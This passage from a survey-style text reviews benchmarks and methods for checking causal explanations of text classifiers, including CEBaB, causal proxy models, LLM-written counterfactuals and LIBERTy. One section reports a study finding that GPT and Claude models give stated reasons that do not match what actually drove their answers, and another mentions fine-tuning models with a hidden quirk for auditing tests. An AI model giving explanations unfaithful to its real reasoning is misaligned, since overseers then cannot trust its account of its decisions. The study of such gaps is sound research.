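| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the aspects are in the same order in both. But BERT responds to service about 45% more strongly than people do, though the columns may not cover exactly the same reviews. An explanation based on people's ratings would be plausible but would understate how much this classifier relies on service. CEBaB therefore scores explanations against the classifier's predictions.

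### Scoring one pair

The main score is the ICaCE-Error. For n pairs, it is

ICaCE-Error = (1/n) Σ Dist(true effectᵢ, predicted effectᵢ)

The true effect is the individual effect measured on the two texts of pair i. The predicted effect is the explanation method's output for that pair, computed without the second text.

The evaluator compares the effects for each pair, then averages the errors. Abraham and colleagues also define a score that averages the effects before comparing them, but they don't use it. That score would miss effects assigned to the wrong reviews.

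Each effect is a vector of five numbers, the changes in the probabilities of one to five stars. Three measures give the distance between two such vectors. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences, and it depends on both the direction and the size of the effects. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores size. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for perpendicular directions and 2 for opposite ones. The difference of norms compares the sizes of the two effects and ignores direction.

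Suppose criticising the lobster moves 0.6 of the probability from four stars to two stars. The true effect is then (0, 0.6, 0, −0.6, 0), and its length is √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85. The table gives scores for four invented predictions.

| Predicted effect | Meaning | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3, 0, −0.3, 0) | Correct direction, half the size | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
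| (0, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) | Correct size, opposite direction | 1.70 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0, 0, −0.6, 0) | Shift from four stars to one | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, −0.6, 0.6) | Shift from four stars to five | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |

No single distance is enough. The difference of norms compares only size, so a prediction in the opposite direction can still get a perfect score. Cosine distance compares only direction, so a prediction that is half the correct size can also get a perfect score.

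All three distances have the weakness of treating the star ratings as five unrelated categories. In the last two rows, predicting one star instead of two, a small mistake, gets the same scores as the absurd prediction that terrible lobster will raise the rating to five stars.

### Results for BERT

Abraham and colleagues tested six published methods and a baseline of their own. CONEXP, TCAV, CausaLM and INLP appeared in earlier sections. INLP, like CausaLM, removes a concept. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to measure each concept's contribution to the prediction. S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label and records how much the predicted output changes.

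The paper's own baseline, Approx, substitutes a real review for the edited one. To estimate the effect of making the food negative, it searches for another review with the aspect labels the edited review should have. It then runs the classifier on that review and subtracts the output for the original. A separate model predicts the aspect labels, so Approx doesn't need human labels for the review it explains.

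The table shows the errors for the BERT classifier. The random guess is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Information about the change | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Old and new value, predicted aspect labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Old and new value, predicted aspect labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Old and new value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
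| INLP | Aspect only | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Aspect only | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Aspect only | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Aspect only | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | None | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Approx had the smallest error in the size of the effect and practically tied with INLP on its direction. Abraham and colleagues conclude that most methods can't beat a simple baseline. That is a fair overall summary, but S-Learner did better than Approx on L2 distance. For an LSTM, an older type of network, Approx had an L2 error of 0.86, barely below the 0.89 of a random guess.

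A likely reason is that the substitute review differs from the original in many ways besides the aspect labels. The effects Approx predicts are realistic in size but noisy, and the L2 distance penalises noise. S-Learner uses only the four labels, so its predictions vary less. With a classifier that only separates good reviews from bad ones, Approx had an L2 error of 0.19, against 0.31 for S-Learner.

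### Why TCAV and CausaLM did badly

TCAV was no better than a random guess on direction, but it had little chance of doing better. A TCAV score describes a whole class, so Abraham and colleagues used the underlying sensitivities for each review and rescaled them to be comparable with differences in probability.

Each concept vector was also computed by separating reviews with an opinion about the aspect from reviews without one, so the vector for food points towards mentioning food, whether the food is good or bad. TCAV also doesn't take into account whether the edit will turn praise into criticism or the reverse. If both kinds of change are equally common, a prediction that ignores the difference will point the right way about as often as the wrong way, and its cosine distance will average about 1.

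On the two-class task, TCAV tied with S-Learner on L2 distance, at 0.31, but its cosine distance was still 1.00. TCAV may have predicted almost no change each time, which would often be nearly correct because many edits don't turn a good review into a bad one.

CausaLM is limited in a different way, because it estimates only the effect of removing a concept. Changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raises BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, but removing the criticism raises it by only 1.00, so even a perfect estimate of removal would capture only about half the effect of the change. If the original review doesn't mention the food, there is nothing to remove. CausaLM's developers also designed it to estimate average effects, and Abraham and colleagues had to drop its averaging step to test individual examples.

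These handicaps don't fully explain CausaLM's result, because INLP has them too and still did better on L2 and cosine distance. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP benefits from intervening on the original classifier, while CausaLM trains a new one. But INLP did worse on cosine distance for GPT-2, scoring 1.00 compared with CausaLM's 0.82.

The results are strong evidence that neither TCAV nor CausaLM, as adapted here, can predict the effect of editing a particular review. They are weaker evidence about the questions the methods were designed to answer.

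### A review chosen at random

A follow-up paper by several of the same researchers, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), makes the scores in the table look less impressive. Its appendix tests a version of Approx that picks any review from the training data, without matching its labels. For BERT, this version had a cosine distance of 0.53, better than every method in the table. It also beat the best earlier cosine distance for each of the other three classifiers.

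A randomly chosen review gives no information about the effect of the food. Its good score probably comes from a term that the true and predicted effects share. Suppose the classifier is certain that the original review has four stars, the edited review two, and the random review one. The true effect is (0, 1, 0, −1, 0) and the predicted effect is (1, 0, 0, −1, 0). Both subtract the output for the original review, so both contain −1 for four stars, and the cosine distance is only 0.5.

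Methods that subtract the classifier's actual output, such as Approx and INLP, thus have an advantage on cosine distance over methods that don't, such as CONEXP and TCAV. The random guess in CEBaB is too weak a baseline for methods that do, because the guess shares no term with the true effect. The randomly chosen review does less well on the other distances. Its L2 error was 0.84 and its difference of norms was about 0.55, so matching the labels helps mainly with the size of the effect.

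Wu and colleagues also tested the best constant answer from the previous section, or something close to it. For each kind of change, this baseline outputs the average effect in the training data, regardless of the review. Its L2 error for BERT was 0.80. A variant that uses people's star ratings and never runs the classifier scored 0.81. Five of the seven methods in the CEBaB table scored between 0.80 and 0.86, so by this measure they were no better at explaining individual predictions than an average computed without the classifier.

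### Causal proxy models

That paper's main proposal is to train a second network, the causal proxy model, to predict how the classifier would respond to an edit. The proxy starts as a copy of the classifier and learns from pairs of original and edited reviews. It learns to match the classifier's output on the original review and, when that review comes with a special token that means "change the food to negative", to match the classifier's output on the edited review.

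To explain a prediction for a new review, the user adds the token, runs the proxy and subtracts the classifier's output for the unchanged review from the proxy's. Nobody has to write an edit at this stage.

In a second version, the information about the change comes from inside the network. Training reserves a block of activations for each aspect (192 numbers in BERT) and pushes the proxy to store the information it needs about that aspect there. To simulate a negative opinion of the food, the user replaces the food block with the one the proxy computes for another review that is negative about the food.

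Wu and colleagues trained proxies on 19,684 pairs with human-written edits. They trained others on pairs of separately written reviews whose labels differed in only one aspect, so they needed no editing. The table shows the errors for BERT. Its first row combines the best earlier result for each distance measure, so it doesn't describe a single method.

| Method | Training pairs | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
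|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results | None | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Human-written edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Proxy with token | Separate reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy with token | Human-written edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy with replaced block | Human-written edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The proxies are much better than the earlier methods and also beat the randomly chosen review on all three distances. S-Learner hardly improved when it trained on the same edits, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. The second version's L2 error rose from 0.45 to 0.79 when Wu and colleagues trained it without the objective of matching the classifier's output on edited reviews.

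The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the proxies trained on edits and the earlier methods didn't. The same group of workers wrote both the training and test edits, so part of the proxies' advantage may come from learning how these people edit. That can't explain all of the advantage, since the proxy trained on separate reviews also beat the earlier results.

A proxy predicts the size and direction of an effect but doesn't show how the classifier produces it, and it is as complicated as the classifier. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the classifier, so that the explanations describe the network in use. For RoBERTa, a proxy with replaced blocks was about as accurate as the original classifier (an F1 of 0.71 against 0.70). The L2 error of its explanations was 0.37 for its own predictions and 0.47 for the classifier's.

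The blocks didn't separate the aspects completely. When Wu and colleagues replaced the food block in a BERT proxy with one from a review that didn't mention food, the correlation between the food label and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%. But the correlations for other aspects also changed.

### What later papers take from CEBaB

Some recent papers use CEBaB as a labelled dataset. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) uses it for classification into five star ratings. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) adds the overall rating to the four aspect labels and uses the most common category among them as the prediction target. Neither task requires predicting the effect of an edit, so good results on them do not measure how accurately a method explains individual predictions.

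Toker and colleagues did keep the original purpose. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, reuses the ICaCE-Error and includes Approx among the methods it tests. They report the mean of the three distances, which hides whether a method fails on direction or on size. The mean also includes the cosine distance, which favors methods that subtract the classifier's output.

### Limits of the edits

CEBaB contains only short restaurant reviews, and its only task is predicting sentiment. Toker and colleagues add that it has just four concepts, with simple relationships between them. Because the writers were told to keep everything else the same, their edits also leave out any effect that changing one aspect would have on another. A method that does well on CEBaB might therefore do worse on long medical notes, where one symptom can lead to several others.

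The 99% success rate shows that workers changed the aspect they were supposed to change, but not that they changed nothing else, since the labels cover only four aspects. A random sample of eight pairs in the paper's appendix includes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" By majority vote, the first is negative about the ambiance and the second expresses no opinion about it. CEBaB therefore treats the pair as removing a complaint about ambiance, but the rating rises from one star to five.

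On average, removing such a complaint raises people's ratings by only 0.91 stars. If the classifier's predictions follow the ratings, a method that correctly predicts a small effect for ambiance would get a large error on this pair. In another pair from the sample, the worker changed "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant", which adds the complaint about noise but also removes the mention of a hotel. Eight pairs are too few to estimate how common such problems are.

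Workers can also reach the same goal in different ways. One might write that the lobster was terrible and another that it was a little dry, and the classifier could respond differently to each. CEBaB contains 176 pairs of edits with the same original and the same goal. Most pairs differed by at most one star in their majority rating, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that the noise has no major impact on the ratings.

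But a one-star difference is about as large as the average effect of changing the service from negative to positive. The comparison also uses people's ratings, while the ICaCE-Error depends on the classifier's predictions. We could estimate the noise as described in the previous section by running the classifier on the 176 double edits.

Toker and colleagues object that people and language models both make small edits to the original text, so a method that generates counterfactuals with a language model can score well by imitating human editing. In their view, a test with human-written counterfactuals measures this imitation instead of causal effects.

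This objection goes too far as a description of CEBaB's reference, which is still the measured difference between the classifier's outputs on two texts. It is more convincing as a warning about rankings, because a method that edits texts the way the workers did has an advantage over one that estimates the concept's effect in some other way.

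## Counterfactuals produced by generative models

A generative model can write thousands of counterfactuals at a fraction of what human writers would cost, and it can make changes that no word list covers. Researchers compare the explained model's output on the original text with its output on the generated version. Some explanation methods use the difference as their estimate of a concept's effect, and some evaluations use it as the reference for scoring other explanations. If similar generators produce the counterfactuals for both, an explanation can score well because it shares the reference's errors.

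### An early attempt with images

Goyal and colleagues generated images with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network with two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list plus labels for the concept and the class. Ideally the list stores everything about the image except its concept and class, so that changing the concept label and decoding again changes only the concept.

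This method has two versions. The "random pairs" version draws a random list of numbers, decodes it with and without the concept, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two generated images. This can only give an average effect. The "edited images" version encodes a real image, decodes it with the opposite concept label, and compares the classifier's outputs for the edited and real images, so it also gives an effect for each image.

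The table compares both with the true average effect, which the researchers knew because they had built the datasets. The percentages show how often the concept appears in each of the two classes. CONEXP is the correlational baseline from earlier sections.

| Dataset | True effect | Random pairs | Edited images | CONEXP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured bars, 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
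| Coloured bars, 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Objects pasted on scenes, 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Objects pasted on scenes, 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Coloured digits, strongest bias | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 |

Random pairs came within about 0.06 of the true effect in every test with bars or pasted objects. Edited images often captured only half of the effect, and in one case about a tenth, possibly because the encoder stored some of the colour in the list of numbers, so changing the label only partly changed the picture. Editing can explain a single image, but it was less accurate than random pairs on all three datasets, though only slightly on the coloured digits.

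Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their generator learns from data in which concepts occur together, so it may produce cars when they ask for bicycles. They expected their method to reduce confounding but not eliminate it.

They therefore propose two checks. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and it did for the coloured digits (0.152, where the maximum is 0.2). Changing a meaningless label assigned at random should have almost no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. As they point out, a generator can pass both checks and still give wrong estimates. A generator that adds a car whenever it adds a bicycle might well pass, because neither check measures what else changes along with the concept.

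For photographs of celebrities, the true effect of blonde hair on a classifier of men and women was unknown, so a second image generator, StarGAN, provided an estimate for comparison. On the most biased data, the edited images gave an effect of 0.513 and StarGAN gave 0.523. This is weaker evidence than the tests with bars, because two generators trained on photographs in which blonde hair goes with make-up might both add make-up when they make hair blonde.

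### Editing a review or finding another one

For text, Gat and colleagues asked ChatGPT to edit the input. They based the prompt on a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which others. The prompt specifies which concept to change and which confounders to keep fixed. It can also list mediators that may change, which are concepts that the changed concept influences and that in turn influence the text. Changing the service in the lobster review to good gives "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."

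Generating an edit for every explanation is slow, so they also developed a matching method, which searches existing reviews for a substitute and can be up to 1,000 times faster. A valid match for the same change is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service," which has the right food, service and ambiance labels but mentions different dishes. To find good matches, they trained an encoder to represent a review similarly to its ChatGPT edits and valid matches, and differently from texts in which the wrong concept had changed.

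They tested these methods on CEBaB, using its human-written edits as the reference. The table shows the mean of the three distances, averaged over five explained models. The last column averages the estimates from ten edits or ten matches.

| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small T5 model trained on CEBaB's human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
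| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx (matching on predicted aspect labels) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the target label | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The model-written edits had slightly more than half the error of the best matching method. The editing habits of CEBaB's workers can't explain much of this result, because ChatGPT did almost as well as the T5 model without being given any examples. Part of the T5 model's success may still come from learning those habits.

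Gat and colleagues also built a benchmark without human editors. GPT-4 rewrote tweets to suggest a different age, gender or job for the writer, and these rewrites served as the reference. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. Gat and colleagues note that the reference is itself model-generated. The edits also predicted the size of an effect much better than its direction. For one of the two explained models, their directional error, measured by cosine distance, was 0.74, not far below the 0.84 for matching.

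### Comparing a model's stated reasons with measured effects

Language models can give reasons for their answers, and an evaluator can use generated counterfactuals to check those reasons. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this for multiple-choice questions that come with a short description of a situation. GPT-4o lists the concepts in the description and rewrites it with one of them changed or removed. The explained model then answers every version 50 times. The effect of a concept C on a question x is

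CE = average over c′ of D( P(answer | x with C = c′), P(answer | x) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they move apart.

A second number, EE, is the share of the model's explanations, across all versions of the question, that cite the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. Because a question may have only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues fit a statistical model to the whole dataset, which pulls the estimate for each question towards the others.

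One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The question is who is generally incompetent, and one of the options is "Undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE / EE | GPT-4o: CE / EE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: CE / EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
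| The event they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, although this barely affected its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which affected them strongly. Correlating the three pairs of numbers for this question directly gives −0.50. Pooling with the other questions changes the estimate to −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

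All three models almost always chose "Undetermined". When the edit removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. In their explanations, they had attributed "Undetermined" to the question's ambiguity, but removing the wealth did not make the question less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models decline to choose when a question mentions social identity. The edits show that the mention affects the models' answers, but not that safety training is the cause.

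GPT-3.5 has the highest score, yet its explanations almost never cite wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answer. When the men swapped wealth, making the one asking for help the rich one, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick him. Claude's score of 0.45 means little, because none of the three concepts had much effect on its answer. Correlation ignores the size of the effects, so tiny differences between them can determine the score.

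On 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The intervals overlap so widely that the models' order is uncertain, and newer models have long replaced all three. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the description of a patient as alert and oriented had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

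The measured effects are only as accurate as GPT-4o's edits, and Matton and colleagues publish some of its mistakes. When it removed a patient's gender, it deleted "man" but left "he" and "his", so the measured effect of gender was probably too small. That could affect their finding that demographic concepts had little effect on the medical answers and that the GPT models' explanations correctly omitted them. In another question, GPT-4o deleted an ultrasound finding but kept the question about where "this adnexal mass" came from. The change in the answers would then include any confusion caused by referring to a mass that was no longer described.

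GPT-4o also listed overlapping concepts, such as how open-minded two friends are and how they view their sexual orientation. Changing one while keeping the other fixed makes little sense, so Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) does something similar for models that answer questions about images. It edits up to two of the visual concepts that an explanation cites, and plans the edits in sequence so that the second still makes sense if, for example, the first removes an object. Five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57 on its yes-or-no measure of faithfulness.

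### LIBERTy: writing the process that writes the texts

Anyone who edits a text to change a concept has to guess what else should change with it. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues avoid this guess by specifying the whole process that produces the texts. Their three datasets contain interviews with nurses, for predicting workplace violence; forum posts about symptoms, for predicting a disease; and personal statements by job applicants, for predicting their quality.

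Each dataset starts with a causal graph and an equation for every concept. In the nurse interviews, gender (G, 1 for male and 0 for female) and race (R, numbered 0 to 3) influence the nurse's department:

D = round(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε), kept between 0 and 3

Here ε is random noise, and the departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2) and emergency (3). A program draws values for all the concepts, and GPT-4o turns them into an interview of about 350 words. GPT-4o also receives a persona (three facts about the nurse) and a template (the questions and their order). These add variety that the concepts don't determine, so they count as noise too. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most likely next word and adds no randomness of its own.

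Judea Pearl's three steps then give a structural counterfactual. One published interview is with James, a 43-year-old African American man (R = 0) who works in psychiatry.

- Abduction recovers the noise behind the original text. Here the program has simply stored it. Suppose that ε was 0.8, which gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7 and rounds to 2, psychiatry.
- Action sets the concept to its new value, in this case G = 0.
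- Prediction recalculates everything downstream with the same noise. The department becomes 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. GPT-4o then writes a new interview with the same persona and template.

The published counterfactual is an interview with a woman in intensive care. Only the value of ε is invented here. The reference effect of gender therefore includes the effect of changing departments. CEBaB's writers, by contrast, had to keep everything except the edited concept the same.

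Both kinds of effect are valid, but they measure different things. On the nurse interviews, changing the race shifted GPT-4o's predictions by 0.724 on average, while it changes the outcome in the data-generating process by 0.484. Going from R = 0 to R = 3 adds 1.2 to the department equation, which usually changes the department, and GPT-4o was very sensitive to the department (1.203), so the larger shift should not be read as racial bias.

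The texts can also change in ways that the graph doesn't include. In one pair of personal statements, the applicant's socioeconomic status rises from low to medium, but the new statement also adds that she has led teams. Formally, this addition is part of the effect of socioeconomic status, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts, though a recruiter would consider it experience.

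Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to check samples. These raters gave the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written them in a parallel world. The raters found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the personal statements.

### Order-faithfulness for a single text

Some explanation methods produce scores on an arbitrary scale, so the distance between a score and the true effect means little. Gat and colleagues defined order-faithfulness for average effects (see the first section), and Toker and colleagues turn it into a score for individual texts. Two possible changes to the same text have true effects t₁ and t₂ and predicted effects m₁ and m₂. The score is the share of classes for which t₁ − t₂ and m₁ − m₂ have the same sign, averaged over texts and pairs of changes.

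In this invented example, the classes are no violence, verbal violence and physical violence.

| | No violence | Verbal | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of changing gender | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| True effect of changing age | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| True difference | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Predicted effect of changing gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Predicted effect of changing age | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
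| Predicted difference | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.09 |

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would not change the score. Guessing the signs would score about 0.5. A difference of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5, so sign errors on trivial differences can lower the score considerably.

### A reversed ranking

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned three on LIBERTy's texts (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen) and only prompted the other two (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the edits for the generation method. The table shows their averages over all models and datasets beside the results Gat and colleagues obtained on CEBaB with one text. The two studies used different underlying models for most of these methods, so only their order is comparable.

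| Method | Error on LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness on LIBERTy | Error on CEBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Model-written edits | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The method that did no better than a random review on CEBaB ranked first on LIBERTy, and the best method on CEBaB ranked last of these five. Only LEACE, which erases a concept from the model's internal representations and was tested only on the disease data, did worse (0.65 and 0.46).

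The gap was smaller when ranking concepts by their average effect. On the nurse interviews, edits scored 0.77 on global order-faithfulness, compared with 0.86 for the best matching method, and the two tied at 0.95 for GPT-4o. Edits can therefore identify which concepts matter overall fairly well, even when they poorly estimate the effects of those concepts on a particular nurse.

According to Toker and colleagues, edits succeed on CEBaB because they imitate human editing. On LIBERTy, the reference follows the equations, which an editor doesn't have, so Gemini can't determine that James would move to intensive care. Matching doesn't have the equations either, but it selects interviews with women from the same process, whose departments are distributed as the equations imply.

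This account fits the nurse interviews better than the disease data. Five of the seven symptoms in the disease data influence no other concept, so an edit that changes only the symptom should usually produce the right concept values. Yet the edits' error was largest on this dataset (0.67, against 0.47 for the interviews and 0.52 for the personal statements), so something other than missed side effects must be involved.

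One possible explanation for matching's win is the origin of the texts. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o wrote both the reference counterfactuals and the texts that the matching methods choose from, using the same prompts, while Gemini wrote the edits. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's way of describing a fever might react differently to Gemini's. Sharing a generator can't be enough for matching to win, though, because ChatGPT's edits won in the tweet benchmark even though GPT-4 wrote the references and most of the candidate texts for matching. The two benchmarks also produce their references differently. GPT-4 edited existing tweets, whereas GPT-4o writes a new text from a list of values. In all three benchmarks, the winning method obtains its texts in the way most similar to how the references were produced.

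The winning encoder also had an advantage with some of the explained models. Both it and one of those models are DeBERTa networks fine-tuned to predict the label. Its error was 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Averaged over the three fine-tuned models, the error was 0.27 for the encoder and 0.53 for edits. For Llama and GPT-4o, which never trained on the generated texts, the error was 0.44 for the encoder and 0.58 for edits. Without the disease data, these errors are closer, at 0.44 and 0.48, although matching still scores clearly higher on order-faithfulness (0.62 against 0.47). For GPT-4o on the personal statements, edits had the lowest error of any method (0.43, against 0.50 for the fine-tuned encoder).

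Averaging probably helped matching as well. Toker and colleagues averaged over three matches and describe nothing similar for the edits. On the disease data, the edits' order-faithfulness for Llama was only 0.10, far below chance, probably because many edits left Llama's output unchanged. If two predicted effects are both exactly zero, they are tied, and a tie doesn't match either possible order. Such ties are rarer when each estimate is an average over three texts.

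The wording of the prompt matters less. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the personal statements and write that the one listing mediators and confounders worked best. But in their results it ranked third on error, at 0.57, behind a prompt that lists all the concepts and lets Gemini adjust related ones (0.54). None of the four came close to the fine-tuned encoder.

Giving Gemini the new values of all the concepts, including the new department, would test their explanation directly. If its edits still did badly, the cause would be how the texts are written rather than an editor's failure to foresee those values.

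### Must counterfactuals be natural?

Toker and colleagues concede that their equations simplify the real world and that their texts are artificial. They argue that this doesn't affect the evaluation, because faithfulness is judged against the model being explained. If a spurious pattern in artificial interviews affects a model's output, a faithful explanation should show that effect. They add that language models now generate a growing share of the texts that classifiers will process in practice.

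The argument holds for the reference, because the difference between a model's outputs on two given texts is a fact about the model, whoever wrote the texts. It also addresses the complaint that LIBERTy's nurses are unrealistic, since the benchmark isn't used to study nursing.

Scoring best on LIBERTy doesn't establish that a method is the best one for real inputs, and people use benchmarks mainly to choose a method. The reversed ranking is a reason for doubt, since a developer would have chosen model-written edits based on CEBaB but the fine-tuned encoder based on LIBERTy. A hospital with real interviews has no obvious reason to trust either choice, because its interviews come from neither CEBaB's editors nor GPT-4o.

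*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that unconstrained model-written edits often drift from the true data distribution, so it draws its counterfactuals from that distribution instead. It also warns against counterfactuals that are too far from the original input. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. Predicting the model's answer about a dollar bill requires the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give. However, real examples near the original differ from it in several respects at once, so they can't isolate the effect of one concept.

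One compromise is to edit real inputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising responses to prompts that were mostly real user conversations, and had an AI agent look for the cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to a and b. Sampling 30 responses for each version reduces the risk of mistaking chance for an effect. Language model judges also removed edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted with any small rewording. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results of the edits as ground truth, not the agent's explanations.

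They then tested three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. A separate AI model saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made its estimates more accurate than they were with the conversation alone, for either of the two models being explained. This held for all three AI models used as the predictor.

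The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden quirk and an AI agent had to find it. This contrast is the most direct evidence so far that a method can succeed on artificial behaviours and fail on natural ones. The comparison isn't exact, because finding a quirk is a different task from predicting the result of an edit, and a conversation may already contain most of what a good predictor needs. The test also leaves out moderate effects, since an edit counted as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it only if the frequency moved by at most 15.
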